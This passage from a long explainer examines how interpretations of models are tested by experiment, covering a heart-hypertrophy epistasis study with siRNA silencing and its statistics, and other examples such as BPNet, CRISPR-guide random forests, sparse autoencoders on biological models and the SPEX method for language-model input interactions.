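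Recent methods look for many small interactions at once. Boyang Fu and colleagues scaled the approach behind MAPIT to data from hundreds of thousands of people, and in *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals of polygenic interaction* they report that some variants' effects depend on the rest of the genome. Pooling the interactions avoids the severe correction needed for testing every pair, but such a result cannot support a particular pair such as *CCDC141* and *IGF1R*. Phantom epistasis remains a possible explanation where the partners lie near the tested variant.

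Neither side's evidence is much help in understanding how genes work inside cells, because a strong biological interaction can produce mostly additive variance. Suppose a trait rises by one unit only in people who have both of two independent variants, each carried by a share *p* of people. The trait's variance is *p*²(1 − *p*²). The best additive model explains 2*p*³(1 − *p*) of it. The interaction accounts for the remaining *p*²(1 − *p*)², which is a fraction (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*) of the total.

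| Carriers of each variant | Total variance | Additive share | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.010 | 18% | 82% |
| 50% | 0.188 | 67% | 33% |
| 90% | 0.154 | 95% | 5% |

The rows differ only in variant frequency, not in biology, as in Mackay and Moore's rare-allele example. When only 10% of people carry each variant, the interaction accounts for most of the variance, but just 1% carry both, and the total variance is so small that a study may miss it. Conversely, de los Campos and colleagues stress that additive effects can produce interaction variance when the causal variants are unmeasured. They conclude that variance estimates from observational data cannot, in general, establish how genes act. The additive view may still be largely right for predicting a trait across a population.

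### What replication was possible

The heart team could not replicate its interactions in a second population because no other large study had both heart scans and genetic data. It did find that *CCDC141* and several genes linked to the other loci have correlated activity in tissue from donated hearts, but this does not show whether the variants interact.

Testing a second population would be more informative for *CCDC141* and *IGF1R* than for *CCDC141* and *TTN*. If the first pair came up again in new participants, chance would be a much less likely explanation. A phantom interaction between *CCDC141* and *TTN* would probably replicate in people of similar ancestry, as many of Hemani's interactions did in Wood's data. A better test for this pair would use a population with different patterns of linkage disequilibrium, where the two markers might no longer track an unmeasured variant.

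## Testing the predicted gene pairs in heart cells

A successful replication would not show what two genes do inside a heart cell. Kay reported in *Behind the Science* (2026) that Euan Ashley, the Stanford professor of medicine who led the heart study with Yu, argues that researchers can establish causality only by manipulating the genes in cells. His team therefore grew human heart muscle cells in the laboratory, silenced three of the predicted genes individually and in pairs, and measured how the cells' size changed.

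### From six loci to 21 genes

Lo-siRF returns pairs of loci, but silencing targets genes. A locus may not act through the gene it is named after. DNA folds inside the nucleus, so an enhancer can touch and regulate a gene hundreds of thousands of letters away.

The team began with the 283 selected variants and added 572 others that are strongly correlated with at least one of them (*r*² above 0.6). The annotation program FUMA then linked the variants to genes in three ways:

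- **Position:** the variant lies within 10,000 letters of the gene.
- **Gene activity:** people with different versions of the variant have different amounts of the gene's RNA in heart or skeletal muscle. The data came from GTEx, a public collection of measurements on donated tissue.
- **DNA contacts:** the variant and the start of the gene lie close together in the folded DNA of the left ventricle, according to a technique called Hi-C.

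Together, the three methods linked the six loci to 21 protein-coding genes. All three linked the loci to *CCDC141* and *IGF1R*. The table shows the evidence for the four loci in the predicted interactions, including data on splicing. The percentages refer to the selected variants at each locus and any variants correlated with them.

| Locus | Links to the gene in its name | Links to other genes |
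|---|---|---|
| *IGF1R* | 82% associated with its activity | All in contact with *SYNM* |
| *CCDC141* | 14% associated with its activity | 22% associated with the splicing of *FKBP7*; over 54% in contact with *TTN* |
| *TTN* | 83% associated with the splicing of *TTN* or *FKBP7* | Nearly half associated with the activity of *FKBP7* |
| *LOC157273;TNKS* | 22% in contact with *TNKS* | 66% associated with the activity of *MFHAS1* or *CLDN23* |

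*IGF1R* was a reasonable choice for the experiment, although *SYNM* was also a candidate. The case for *CCDC141* is weaker because more than half the variants at its locus are linked to *TTN*. Like *FKBP7*, *TTN* could be a single gene through which both loci act. The team acknowledges as a limitation that lo-siRF groups variants by position, regardless of whether they affect the same gene.

The team also checked whether the selected genes share functions or regulators more often than other genes do. It compared pairs of selected genes with all 72,771 pairs of the 382 genes near variants that passed the GWAS filter. For each pair, it divided the number of regulators the two genes share by the number that regulate at least one of them. Sixteen pairs of selected genes scored high enough for a p-value below 0.05. The 20 selected genes in this analysis form 190 pairs, so nine or ten would reach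 that threshold by chance. The excess is modest, and the pairs are not independent because each gene belongs to 19 of them.

### Gene activity in 313 human hearts

Next, the team looked at RNA from 177 failing hearts removed during transplants and 136 hearts from donors without heart failure. For each group, it built a co-expression network, which connects two genes strongly if their activity tends to rise and fall together across hearts. It then compared the connections between the selected genes with those between all other gene pairs.

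The 2023 preprint of *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* reported a strong connection between *CCDC141* and *TTN* in the healthy hearts (p = 0.0026). The connection was also strong in the failing hearts (p = 0.006), but significantly weaker than in the healthy ones (p = 0.002). The 2024 version adds strong connections in healthy hearts between *CCDC141* and three other genes, *FKBP7*, *SYNM* and *LYSMD4*. The last two are linked to the *IGF1R* locus. These three connections were not strong in the failing hearts.

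*IGF1R* is not on this list. In the 2023 analysis of healthy hearts, *CCDC141* and *TTN* were in a group of genes involved in energy metabolism, while *IGF1R* was in a group that responds to misfolded proteins. The network therefore supports a link between *CCDC141* and the neighbourhood of *IGF1R*, but not a link between *CCDC141* and *IGF1R* itself, which is the gene the team silenced.

Co-expression can show that two genes are active under similar conditions, which makes a shared function more plausible, but not that one gene's effect depends on the other. For example, suppose two genes are active only in muscle cells, and some tissue samples contain more muscle and less scar tissue than others. The genes' RNA levels will rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. Heart failure changes the mix of cells, so it could also weaken this correlation.

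Comparing *CCDC141* and *TTN* with all other gene pairs is too easy a test, because neighbouring genes such as these often have correlated activity due to shared enhancers. Other neighbouring pairs would be a better comparison. The 2023 preprint nevertheless describes the network as confirming the *CCDC141*–*TTN* interaction. The 2024 version softens this, and its corresponding heading refers to strong co-expression.

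### Growing the cells and silencing the genes

The team used stem cells derived from a 45-year-old woman with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. One of her two copies of *MYH7*, which encodes a motor protein that makes heart muscle contract, carries a mutation called R403Q. For a healthy comparison, the team used a second line of stem cells without the mutation. They turned both lines into heart muscle cells over 40 days with a sequence of chemical treatments. The cells with the mutation were larger on average, and some were very large.

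The team silenced genes with short interfering RNAs (siRNAs). Each siRNA matches part of the RNA message copied from one gene, and the cell's own machinery uses it as a guide to destroy that message. The cell then makes less of the protein, although the gene itself stays intact. The cells received one of six treatments for 48 hours:

- siRNA against *CCDC141*, *IGF1R* or *TTN* alone
- siRNAs against *CCDC141* and *IGF1R*, or against *CCDC141* and *TTN*
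- a scrambled siRNA, designed not to match any of the cell's messages

The scrambled siRNA is necessary because the delivery procedure can itself stress cells and change their size.

Linkage disequilibrium makes it hard to separate the effects of the neighbouring genes *CCDC141* and *TTN* in human genetic data, but an siRNA can target either gene's mRNA without directly affecting the other's. An unmeasured variant also cannot produce a false interaction in this experiment, because the cells within a line have the same DNA whichever treatment they receive.

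One weakness of the design is that the team used only one siRNA sequence per gene. An siRNA can also lower the activity of other genes whose messenger RNA it partly matches, and a second sequence for each gene would have helped rule this out. The team reports a dose of 75 nanomolar per treatment, but not whether two siRNAs given together shared that dose. If they did, the cells received half as much siRNA against each gene as in the single-gene treatments; otherwise, they received twice as much siRNA in total as the controls.

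### Measuring cells one at a time

To measure the cells, the team detached them from their dishes and pumped them through a spiral channel 0.6 mm wide. Currents in the curved channel drag cells sideways, while other forces push them away from the walls. The balance of these forces depends on a cell's size, so large cells gather near the inner wall and small ones near the outer wall. The two groups leave through separate outlets and pass a high-speed camera in narrow streams, which keeps them in focus.

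The camera took 700 pictures per second. For each treatment in each repeat of the experiment, the team analysed 21,000 pictures, or 30 seconds of film. Software outlined every cell, measured its area and calculated the diameter of a circle with the same area. The main results include about 293,000 cells with silenced genes.

The software discarded clumps, debris and oddly shaped cells. This could bias the results, because the team found that silencing also changed the cells' shape and texture. If one treatment made large cells more irregular, the software would discard more of them, and the remaining cells would be smaller on average. Dying cells can also shrink and become irregular, but the methods do not describe a test of cell survival.

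### What happened to cell size

The table gives the change in median diameter relative to cells that received the scrambled siRNA. The figures come from the 2023 preprint and are the same in the 2024 version. The ± values are standard deviations across 1,000 bootstrap samples.

| Silenced | Cells with the *MYH7* mutation | Healthy cells |
|---|---|---|
| *IGF1R* | −5.3% ± 0.4% | −6.6% ± 0.5% |
| *CCDC141* | −3.2% ± 0.5% | No effect |
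| *CCDC141* and *IGF1R* | −8.5% ± 0.3% | −9.3% ± 0.5% |
| *CCDC141* and *TTN* | −3.3% ± 0.4% | −5.8% ± 0.6% |

The team shows the effect of silencing *TTN* alone in a chart but doesn't give the number in the text. It reports that silencing *TTN* had a larger effect than silencing *CCDC141* in healthy cells and a smaller one in cells with the mutation.

A round cell's volume is proportional to the cube of its diameter, so an 8.5% reduction in diameter reduces its volume by 23%. If silencing both *CCDC141* and *IGF1R* had the same effect in a living heart, it could substantially reduce the size of overgrown muscle cells.

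Silencing *IGF1R* alone produced 62% of the effect of silencing both genes in the pair in heart cells with the mutation, and 71% in healthy cells. These results do not fit Kay's statement that altering only one of the genes left heart cells relatively unaffected compared with altering several.

### Do the effects add up?

In cells with the *MYH7* mutation, silencing *IGF1R* alone reduced the diameter by 5.3%, and silencing *CCDC141* alone reduced it by 3.2%. Silencing both reduced it by 8.5%, the sum of the separate effects. The combined uncertainty is about 0.7 percentage points if the three errors are independent, so a small interaction is possible, but the figures provide no evidence of one.

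A multiplicative rule gives almost the same prediction. If the two treatments leave 94.7% and 96.8% of the original diameter, both together should leave 91.7%, a reduction of 8.3%.

In healthy cells, the separate effects add up to 6.6%, but silencing both genes reduced the diameter by 9.3%. If the estimate for *CCDC141* alone is about as uncertain as the others, the 2.7-point excess is about three times its standard error. If *CCDC141* really has no effect alone, no rescaling could remove this interaction, as with trait 3 in the opening section.

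But the team's tests of the separate effects make "no effect" hard to interpret. The team compared each batch of cells with its own control and reported the largest p-value from any batch. This rule guards against claiming an effect that doesn't exist, but it can miss a real one. *CCDC141* could have reduced cell size in all but one batch and still been reported as non-significant. If its true effect in healthy cells were 2.7%, close to the 3.2% in cells with the mutation, the excess would disappear.

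The results for *CCDC141* and *TTN* are more puzzling. In cells with the mutation, silencing both genes reduced the diameter by 3.3%, hardly more than the 3.2% for *CCDC141* alone. If silencing *TTN* alone also shrinks these cells, the joint effect is probably less than additive. In healthy cells, silencing *CCDC141* alone had no effect, but the team reports that silencing both genes had a greater effect than silencing either one, which suggests a more than additive joint effect. The 2024 version states that the interaction runs in opposite directions in the two kinds of cells.

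### Why the p-values are so small

Both preprints report a p-value below 0.0001 for the interaction between *CCDC141* and *IGF1R*, even in cells with the mutation, where the percentages add up exactly. The test uses the regression

*y* = μ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + β₁₂*x*₁*x*₂ + ε,

where *y* is a cell's diameter in micrometres, μ is a baseline for its batch, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 1 if the team silenced the corresponding gene and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β₁₂ is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate ones. A quantile regression estimates the coefficients for the median or another point in the size distribution, such as the 90th percentile.

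For the median, this is the same definition of additivity as in the calculation above. If the regression used the same cells and weighted the batches in the same way, β₁₂ would be close to zero for cells with the mutation, and if it were exactly zero, a large sample could not make it significant.

However, the regression did not use all the same cells as the percentages in the table, which average two to four batches. Silencing was more complete in some batches than in others. For the 2023 preprint, the team used the batches with the most complete silencing, and the 2024 version specifies that silencing had to remove more than 60% of the message. The interaction may therefore be present in the selected batches but not in the overall average. The team had a good reason for the selection, but readers cannot use the percentages to check the test.

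The p-value may also refer to larger cells, since the team tested several points between the median and the 90th percentile, and the sentence reporting the result does not identify which one. Silencing either pair affected large cells more than small ones, a pattern the team did not see after silencing single genes. The effects of the two genes in a pair could therefore be additive at the median but not among the largest cells, which matter most for hypertrophy.

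Because so many cells are measured, even a small departure from additivity can be highly significant. Suppose diameters follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20% of the median, and the camera records 20,000 cells per treatment. If every cell counts as an independent observation, the interaction has a standard error of only 0.35 percentage points, and a departure of about 1.4 points would give a p-value below 0.0001.

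The team's bootstrap test used 10,000 samples, so the lowest p-value it could report was 0.0001. A result reported as "below 0.0001" could have just reached this limit or been much stronger.

For the 2024 version, the team repeated the test with an ordinary linear regression, and again after converting the diameters to ranks and mapping the ranks onto a normal distribution. The p-values and directions of the interactions were similar, so the result does not depend on measuring diameter in micrometres. These checks still treat individual cells as the observations.

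### Thousands of cells, but few batches

Cells from one batch are not independent replicates, because they grew from the same stem cells, received siRNA at the same time and passed through the device together. The team treated four wells of cells per condition but combined them before imaging, so the wells do not provide separate measurements. Each treatment has two to four independent repeats.

Filming more cells makes the estimate for each batch more precise, but does not show how much the effect would vary in new batches. Suppose each group's median varies between batches, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The interaction combines four groups, so with three batches its standard error would be about 1.2 points, however many cells were filmed. The 2.7-point excess in healthy cells would then have a p-value of about 0.14.

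The regression includes a separate baseline for each batch, which removes differences that affect all cells in a batch equally. But it assumes the interaction is the same in every batch. A more convincing analysis would estimate β₁₂ separately for each batch and report each estimate.

Testing each batch separately makes the effects on size more credible, because a significant result means that the difference appeared in every batch. The evidence that silencing *IGF1R* shrinks these cells is therefore stronger than the evidence that its effect depends on *CCDC141*. The team names the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is designed for paired measurements, but cells in different groups are not paired, so it may have meant the rank-sum test.

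Another limitation is that all the cells with the mutation descend from one patient, and more batches would not change that. Her other variants could influence how her cells respond. Testing cells from several patients and several healthy people would show whether the results apply more widely.

### Which pairs the team tested

Lo-siRF predicted three interactions, and the preprints describe experiments on two of them. The team did not test the third, between *CCDC141* and *TNKS*. It is unclear which gene they should have silenced, since the variants at the *TNKS* locus are more often linked to *MFHAS1* or *CLDN23* than to *TNKS*. More than 95% of these variants lie in DNA that is normally inactive in the left ventricle. The team suggests that the locus may be inactive unless a partner is present, but the variants may also have no effect in the left ventricle.

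More importantly, the preprints include no control pairs, such as ones that lo-siRF had considered and rejected. The scrambled siRNA shows what happens when no gene is silenced, but not how often the effects of two arbitrary heart genes would depart from additivity. If most pairs showed such a departure in a test with tens of thousands of cells, two positive results would be weak evidence that lo-siRF can identify interactions. A better experiment would include perhaps 20 unpredicted pairs whose genes have similar separate effects, and would hide the predictions from the people analysing the images.

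The team may have tested one pair that lo-siRF had not predicted, *IGF1R* and *TTN*, for the published paper. The preprints report tests only of pairs that include *CCDC141*, but Kay writes that every pairing of *CCDC141*, *TTN* and *IGF1R* reduced cell size. The abstract of the 2025 version of *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* also refers more broadly to "interactions between CCDC141, TTN and IGF1R", but gives no effect sizes. The *IGF1R* and *TTN* pair could serve as a control. If its effects were additive, lo-siRF's predictions would look more specific. If they departed from additivity as much as those of the predicted pairs, the experiment would give less support to lo-siRF's ranking. A reduction in cell size alone doesn't show whether the effects were additive.

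The predictions were also easy to satisfy because they did not specify a direction. A joint effect larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects counted as an interaction, and the team found both. The team measured the cells' size, roundness and irregularity of texture. Three measures, two gene pairs and two cell lines allow 12 tests of non-additivity, and more if different points in the size distribution are tested separately.

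Some of these results agree. Silencing *CCDC141* and *IGF1R* together had a more than additive effect on texture in both kinds of cells and on roundness in cells with the mutation. For *CCDC141* and *TTN*, however, the joint effect on roundness was more than additive in cells with the mutation and less than additive in healthy ones, the reverse of the pattern suggested by the size measurements.

### Incomplete silencing

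To check the silencing, the team measured how much of each gene's messenger RNA remained after the cells had passed through the device. It made five to nine measurements per treatment in healthy cells and three in cells with the mutation. RNA levels are only an indirect guide to protein levels, especially after 48 hours, because some muscle proteins last for days.

Additive effects can look like an interaction if siRNAs silence their targets to different degrees alone and together. Suppose that completely silencing one gene would shrink cells by 10%, completely silencing another would shrink them by 5%, and partial silencing has a proportional effect. If each siRNA removes 60% of its target when used alone, the separate effects are 6% and 3%. If each removes 80% when they are used together, the joint effect is 12%, which is 3 points more than the sum of the separate effects even though the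 genes don't interact. The opposite error can also occur, because two siRNAs compete for the same machinery in the cell and may each work less well together.

The 60% cut-off reduces this problem but does not remove it, as the example shows. For the 2024 version, the team also simulated unequal silencing and found that, with the weak signals it considers realistic, the differences it had observed would not usually cause many false positives. Including each batch's measured silencing in the regression would have addressed the problem more directly.

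### From a silenced gene to a common variant

Even a well-replicated interaction between silenced genes would not show that the variants found by lo-siRF interact. An siRNA removes most of a gene's messenger RNA for two days in a mature cell. A common variant usually has a much smaller effect, but it lasts a lifetime and may act during development or in other organs. At the *TTN* locus, 62% of the protein-coding variants change the protein's sequence, an effect that silencing does not reproduce.

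The difference in strength matters more for an interaction than for separate effects. Suppose each gene's separate effect is proportional to the activity it loses, and the interaction is proportional to the product of the two losses. If a variant lowers a gene's activity by 5% instead of 80%, its separate effect is 16 times smaller. With two such variants, the interaction is 16² = 256 times smaller, so the 2.7-point excess in healthy cells would shrink to about 0.01 points. A search of a few thousand people would probably not detect such a small interaction. Cells may instead respond only when gene activity falls below a threshold, but then small changes in activity might have no effect at all.

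Silencing may also change a gene's activity in the opposite direction from a variant, because silencing always lowers activity while a variant can raise or lower it. lo-siRF's signs do not indicate which the variant does. The measurements also differ, because heart mass depends on the number of muscle cells and the amount of scar tissue as well as on cell size.

The team acknowledges part of this gap by saying it is mainly interested in biological rather than statistical epistasis. The silencing experiment was a sensible next step for that purpose because it tested whether the genes near the selected variants can affect heart cells and whether their effects combine additively.

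Gene editing could test the variants more directly. Researchers could introduce the variant at the *CCDC141* locus, the one at the *IGF1R* locus, or both into otherwise identical stem cells, then compare the resulting heart cells with unedited ones. They would first have to identify the causal variants, and would probably need far more than two to four batches because the differences are likely to be much smaller than those caused by silencing.

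## Other model interpretations tested by experiment

The heart study moved from the claim that a forest uses two loci together to the claim that two genes act together in cells, and these claims need separate tests. Researchers test a claim about a model by changing its inputs or internal parts and recording how the output changes, but they have to change something in cells to test a claim about cells.

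Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, drew a related distinction for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. Suppose a model predicts 10 when feature A is present and 0 when absent, and ignores feature B. In the data, A is present half the time, and B is present exactly when A is. When both are present, the prediction is 5 points above average. One way to calculate Shapley values fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones, and credits all 5 points to A. Another fills them in with values that usually accompany the known ones, so knowing B reveals A, and each feature gets 2.5 points.

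Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the purpose, and compare credit scoring with biological discovery. Neither version can replace an experiment. If A causes the outcome and B merely accompanies A, altering B in the laboratory won't change the outcome, even though the second calculation gives B half the credit.

### An enzyme's bias in a model of open DNA

A model can also learn a real pattern that comes from the measuring technique. Biologists find accessible DNA in a cell by treating the DNA with DNase I, an enzyme that cuts exposed DNA, and recording where the cuts fall. The enzyme cuts some DNA sequences more readily than others, so a neural network trained to predict the cuts learns this cutting bias along with the sequences that regulate genes.

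*ChromBPNet* shows the effect at a site on human chromosome 20. Scores of each DNA letter's contribution to the uncorrected prediction highlighted the enzyme's preferred sequences. The scores described the network correctly, but the highlighted letters were not evidence of gene regulation. The developers trained a separate network on background DNA to learn the enzyme's preferences and removed that network's contribution. The corrected scores highlighted binding sequences for two transcription factors, CTCF and ZBTB7A. Two simpler corrections left the enzyme's pattern in place.

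### CRISPR guides at Oak Ridge

CRISPR-Cas9 cuts DNA where it matches a 20-letter guide RNA, and some guides work much better than others. A group at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where researchers had built the supercomputer version of iRF, used iRF to find out why. In *Quantum biological insights into CRISPR-Cas9 sgRNA efficiency from explainable-AI driven feature engineering* (2023), Noshay, Walker and colleagues trained it on 32,374 guides for the bacterium *E. coli*. The features included the letters at each position and calculated chemical properties of the paired bases.

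The most important feature was the HOMO–LUMO gap of the base pair at position 20, the end of the guide where Cas9 begins to open the double helix. This gap is the energy difference between a molecule's highest occupied electron orbital and its lowest empty one. It accounted for more than 6% of the variation in cutting efficiency. Noshay and colleagues suggest it may reflect changes in the shape of the DNA as Cas9 attaches.

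They tested the forest on a new library of 120,000 guides. Most bacteria cannot rejoin a cut chromosome, so a guide that works kills its host and becomes rarer in the culture. They compared each guide's abundance before and after, and added control plasmids to check for cutting, escape from cutting and DNA left over after washing. They then selected the 2,500 guides at each end of the efficiency range. A forest trained on equally extreme guides from the older data had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve of 0.86 in cross-validation and 0.76 on the new guides (guessing would give 0.5).

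This is a real test of the forest's predictions on new data, although the 5,000 guides make up only 4% of the library and should be the easiest to classify. It does not test the chemical explanation. Noshay and colleagues calculated the chemical properties from the letters, so the letter at position 20 fixes both the HOMO–LUMO gap and the strength of the hydrogen bonds there. We cannot tell from the forest which of these properties matters, or whether either does. On 8,094 held-out guides from the older data, the letters alone predicted efficiency about as well as the chemical properties did.

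| Features | *R*² | Correlation with measured efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Letters at each position | 0.260 | 0.491 |
| Chemical properties | 0.242 | 0.492 |
| Both, plus five summary measures | 0.249 | 0.502 |

To test the explanation, researchers would have to change the gap without changing the letter, perhaps with chemically modified bases. None of the experiments did this, so they tested none of the chemical claims. *Domain-specific introduction to machine learning terminology, pitfalls and opportunities*, a review of such models, had already warned that a high-ranking feature is "not necessarily indicative of its biological influence" and recommended further CRISPR experiments.

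The forest trained on bacteria also failed on human guides. The correlation between predicted and measured efficiency was 0.016 according to the text and 0.066 according to a table, close to zero either way. A forest trained on human data reached about 0.50 but relied more on positions 5 to 15. The failure doesn't refute the rule for position 20 as a description of how Cas9 works. A base pair has the same chemistry in both species, but human cells package their DNA differently and can repair cuts that would kill a bacterium.

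### Spacing rules for DNA-binding proteins

An earlier study did change the DNA that its model had identified as important. *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (Avsec, Weilert and colleagues, 2021) measured where four transcription factors (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) bind in mouse embryonic stem cells. The study trained a neural network called BPNet to predict the binding at each letter of DNA from the sequence alone, in 147,974 regions of 1,000 letters each. On chromosomes not used in training, BPNet predicted where binding peaks within a region about as accurately as a repeat of the experiment did. It predicted the total amount of binding less well, with a correlation of 0.62 compared with 0.94 between repeats.

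Transcription factors recognise short sequences called motifs. To find out how one motif affects binding at another, Avsec and colleagues varied the distance between them in the network's input and recorded the predicted binding. This tested a claim about the network, and it led to the hypotheses that, in cells, one protein often helps another bind but not the reverse, and that Nanog binds best when the spacing between motifs matches the turns of the double helix.

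They report that point mutations made with CRISPR confirmed the directional cooperation. Such an experiment can control for general damage to the region. If protein A helps B to bind but B does not help A, breaking A's motif should reduce the binding of both, while breaking B's motif should reduce only B's. General damage would not produce this asymmetry. But editing tests a rule one site at a time, and the network's readout had mapped 241,005 motifs, so confirmation at the edited sites gives little information about how often the rule holds across the genome.

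A broader check used published data from other researchers, who had removed Oct4 or Sox2 from cells and measured which DNA became less accessible. BPNet's top-ranked motifs matched the affected regions better than the top-ranked motifs from two standard motif-finding programs. The experiment changed the proteins themselves, so this match is good evidence that BPNet had located working motifs, but the experiment did not test the spacing rules.

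A different method provides some support for the spacing of Nanog's partners. *MEPP* reports that, in the same type of cell, Sox2 motifs were most common at intervals of about ten letters around bound Nanog motifs, which is roughly one full turn of the double helix. This agreement makes an error specific to BPNet less likely, but both analyses used data from natural sequences, in which no motif had been moved.

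BPNet also showed why counting motifs in the genome can mislead. Of the 51 patterns it first found, 18 were unusually long, and most of those came from retrotransposons, pieces of DNA that spread by copying themselves. The copies carry the same motifs at the same distances, so a fixed spacing between motifs can be very common simply because the copies share an ancestor. Linkage disequilibrium creates associations between variants in a similar way.

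Later projects applied such networks far more widely. *JASPAR 2026*, an update to a database of binding motifs, includes BPNet motifs for 240 transcription factors. Its curators checked these against separate evidence from experiments outside cells, which supports single motifs but not interactions between them. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* describes simulated insertions of 138 motif pairs in models of 189 cell types. With 100 sequences and five versions of each model, this required at least 13 million predictions. No laboratory could edit that many sites, but the simulations show only whether the models' predictions for a pair are consistent.

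### Features of genomic and protein language models

Genomic and protein language models learn by predicting the letters of DNA or protein sequences, much as text models learn by predicting words. Researchers interpret them with sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers then look for the sequences that activate each feature.

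Researchers usually check features by comparing them with existing annotations. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports features that match the boundaries of exons, transcription-factor binding sites and viral DNA in bacterial genomes. Goodfire, a company that interprets AI models, extracted features from one of Evo 2's layers and compared them with known biological concepts on a large scale. In *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, extracted features were easier to interpret than raw model activity in 42 of 55 comparisons based on human genome annotations. Like the literature check on the fly pairs, these comparisons favour what biologists already know.

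The abstract of the Evo 2 paper also mentions laboratory validation of the model's ability to design DNA sequences. The model generated sequences with the help of other predictive models, and experiments confirmed that they had the intended pattern of accessible DNA. This result would support the interpretation of a feature only if researchers had changed that feature and predicted the effect.

*Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* describes such changes inside a protein model adapted to measurements of variants of alpha-amylase, an enzyme that breaks down starch. The researchers chose features that correlated with the variants' measured performance, then fixed them at chosen values or switched them off while the model generated new sequences. This raised the enzymes' predicted activity, so the features do influence the model's output. But if the prediction has the same errors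 as the features, predicted activity could rise while real activity stays the same.

Features with no known meaning are the most interesting for discovery. *InterPLM* (2024) used features to propose annotations missing from protein databases, and *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* treats unexplained but predictive features as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. A laboratory could test such a hypothesis by mutating the part of the protein that activates the feature, mutating matched positions that don't activate it, and comparing the effects. Without the matched positions, a loss of function might only show that most mutations damage the protein.

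### SPEX and interactions between words

With language models, researchers often want to understand the model itself. Yu and colleagues at Berkeley developed the Spectral Explainer (SPEX) to find interactions among a model's inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review that contains "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately treat "never" and "fails" as positive, although the praise comes from the two words together.

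SPEX hides some of the words, runs the model, and records a number such as the score for "positive review". Suppose the score is 3 with both words visible, −1 with only "never", −3 with only "fails", and 1 with neither. Adding "never" alone lowers the score by 2 and adding "fails" alone lowers it by 4, so if the effects were additive, the score with both would be 1 − 2 − 4 = −5. The actual score is 8 points higher. A quarter of this gap is 2, and SPEX's coefficient for the interaction is the average of this quantity over all ways of hiding the other words. The coefficient is zero if the two words never interact.

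A text of *n* words has 2ⁿ such coefficients, one for each possible set of words. SPEX assumes that nearly all are close to zero, and finds the large ones in three steps:

1. It hides words in carefully chosen patterns, so that the outputs give the sums of large groups of coefficients. If a group contains only one large coefficient, the sum nearly equals it.
2. To identify the words behind that coefficient, it repeats the runs after switching certain words between hidden and visible. The coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched words. For {never, fails}, switching "never" alone changes the sign, while switching both does not.
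3. The sequence of sign changes works like a coded message that spells out the set. An error-correcting code, a tool from digital communication, recovers the message despite noise. SPEX then uses the coefficients it has found to help separate the remaining groups.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions of up to five words in a text of 100 words. Such a text has 75 million possible sets of exactly five words. Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to texts with up to about 1,000 inputs, whereas earlier methods for interactions could handle about 20. They acknowledge that the method can fail if many coefficients are large.

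Butler and colleagues reduced the number of runs about tenfold by fitting decision trees to the model's outputs and reading the interactions from the trees. They used boosted trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. Random forests did worse, which they attribute to forests' difficulty with sums of several effects. iRF relies on random forests, and the LSSFind simulations had shown a similar weakness when two larger rules acted at once.

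### What the tests of SPEX measure

Kang and colleagues mainly test faithfulness, using the coefficients to predict the model's output for 10,000 new random patterns of hidden words and calculating *R*². SPEX improved on methods without interactions by up to about 20%. This is direct evidence of how the model behaves, but only on heavily damaged text. A random pattern hides each word with probability one half, so a 256-word review keeps about 128 words, give or take 8, and practically none of the test patterns resemble the full review.

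A second measure partly fills this gap by removing the words that SPEX identifies as most influential from the full text and recording how much the output changes. On long inputs, removing these words changed the output more than removing the words chosen by methods that score each word separately. This shows that the words matter as a group, although a group can have a large effect even if its words don't interact.

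Kang and colleagues also used questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which people have marked the sentences needed for each answer. They calculated the share of marked sentences in each of the ten strongest interactions, then averaged these shares. If people marked sentences 2, 7 and 9, the set {2, 7, 9} scores 1 and {2, 5} scores 0.5. But {2}, {7} and {9} would also each score 1, so a method can score well by finding relevant sentences without finding any interaction. The measure also assumes that the model answers the way a person would, but a model might have already learned the answer and not need those sentences.

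Kang and colleagues' most suggestive example is a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no need to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that the two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the error. They suggest that the model may have been following the familiar version of the puzzle. One could test this by replacing the trolley with another vehicle in many versions of the text and changing unrelated words in others as controls.

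The same approach works on a model's internal parts. Butler and colleagues treated attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text, as the features. They searched for combinations of heads that affected how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answered multiple-choice questions. Using these interactions let them remove more heads than scoring each head separately did. Removing heads directly tests a claim about how the model works, and researchers can repeat the test thousands of times without a laboratory.

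### Evidence from outside the model

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes five levels of evidence for interpretation methods. The highest requires researchers to act on an interpretation and confirm the expected result in the world. The paper rates iRF "Robust" at this level and SPEX "Unaddressed". Yu helped develop both methods, so the ratings are not one group's judgment of a rival's work.

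The iRF rating is too high for interactions. It is based on published support for 80% of the fly pairs and on four of five predictions that held in the heart-cell experiment. The highest level requires new tests, but the fly comparison used results that were already published. The five heart-cell predictions include single genes as well as pairs, so four out of five is not a success rate for interactions.

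Sanchez and Yu give the same top rating to generative causal testing, which uses language models to study the brain. Researchers first train a model to predict brain activity from text and collect the phrases with the strongest predicted response in a given region. A language model summarises these phrases as a concept and writes a new story about it. The researchers then scan people's brains to see whether the region responds to the story. Sanchez and Yu report that success rates varied and were generally below 80%. A response supports the claim that the region reacts to the concept, regardless of how the language model works internally.

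### What carries over from the gene work

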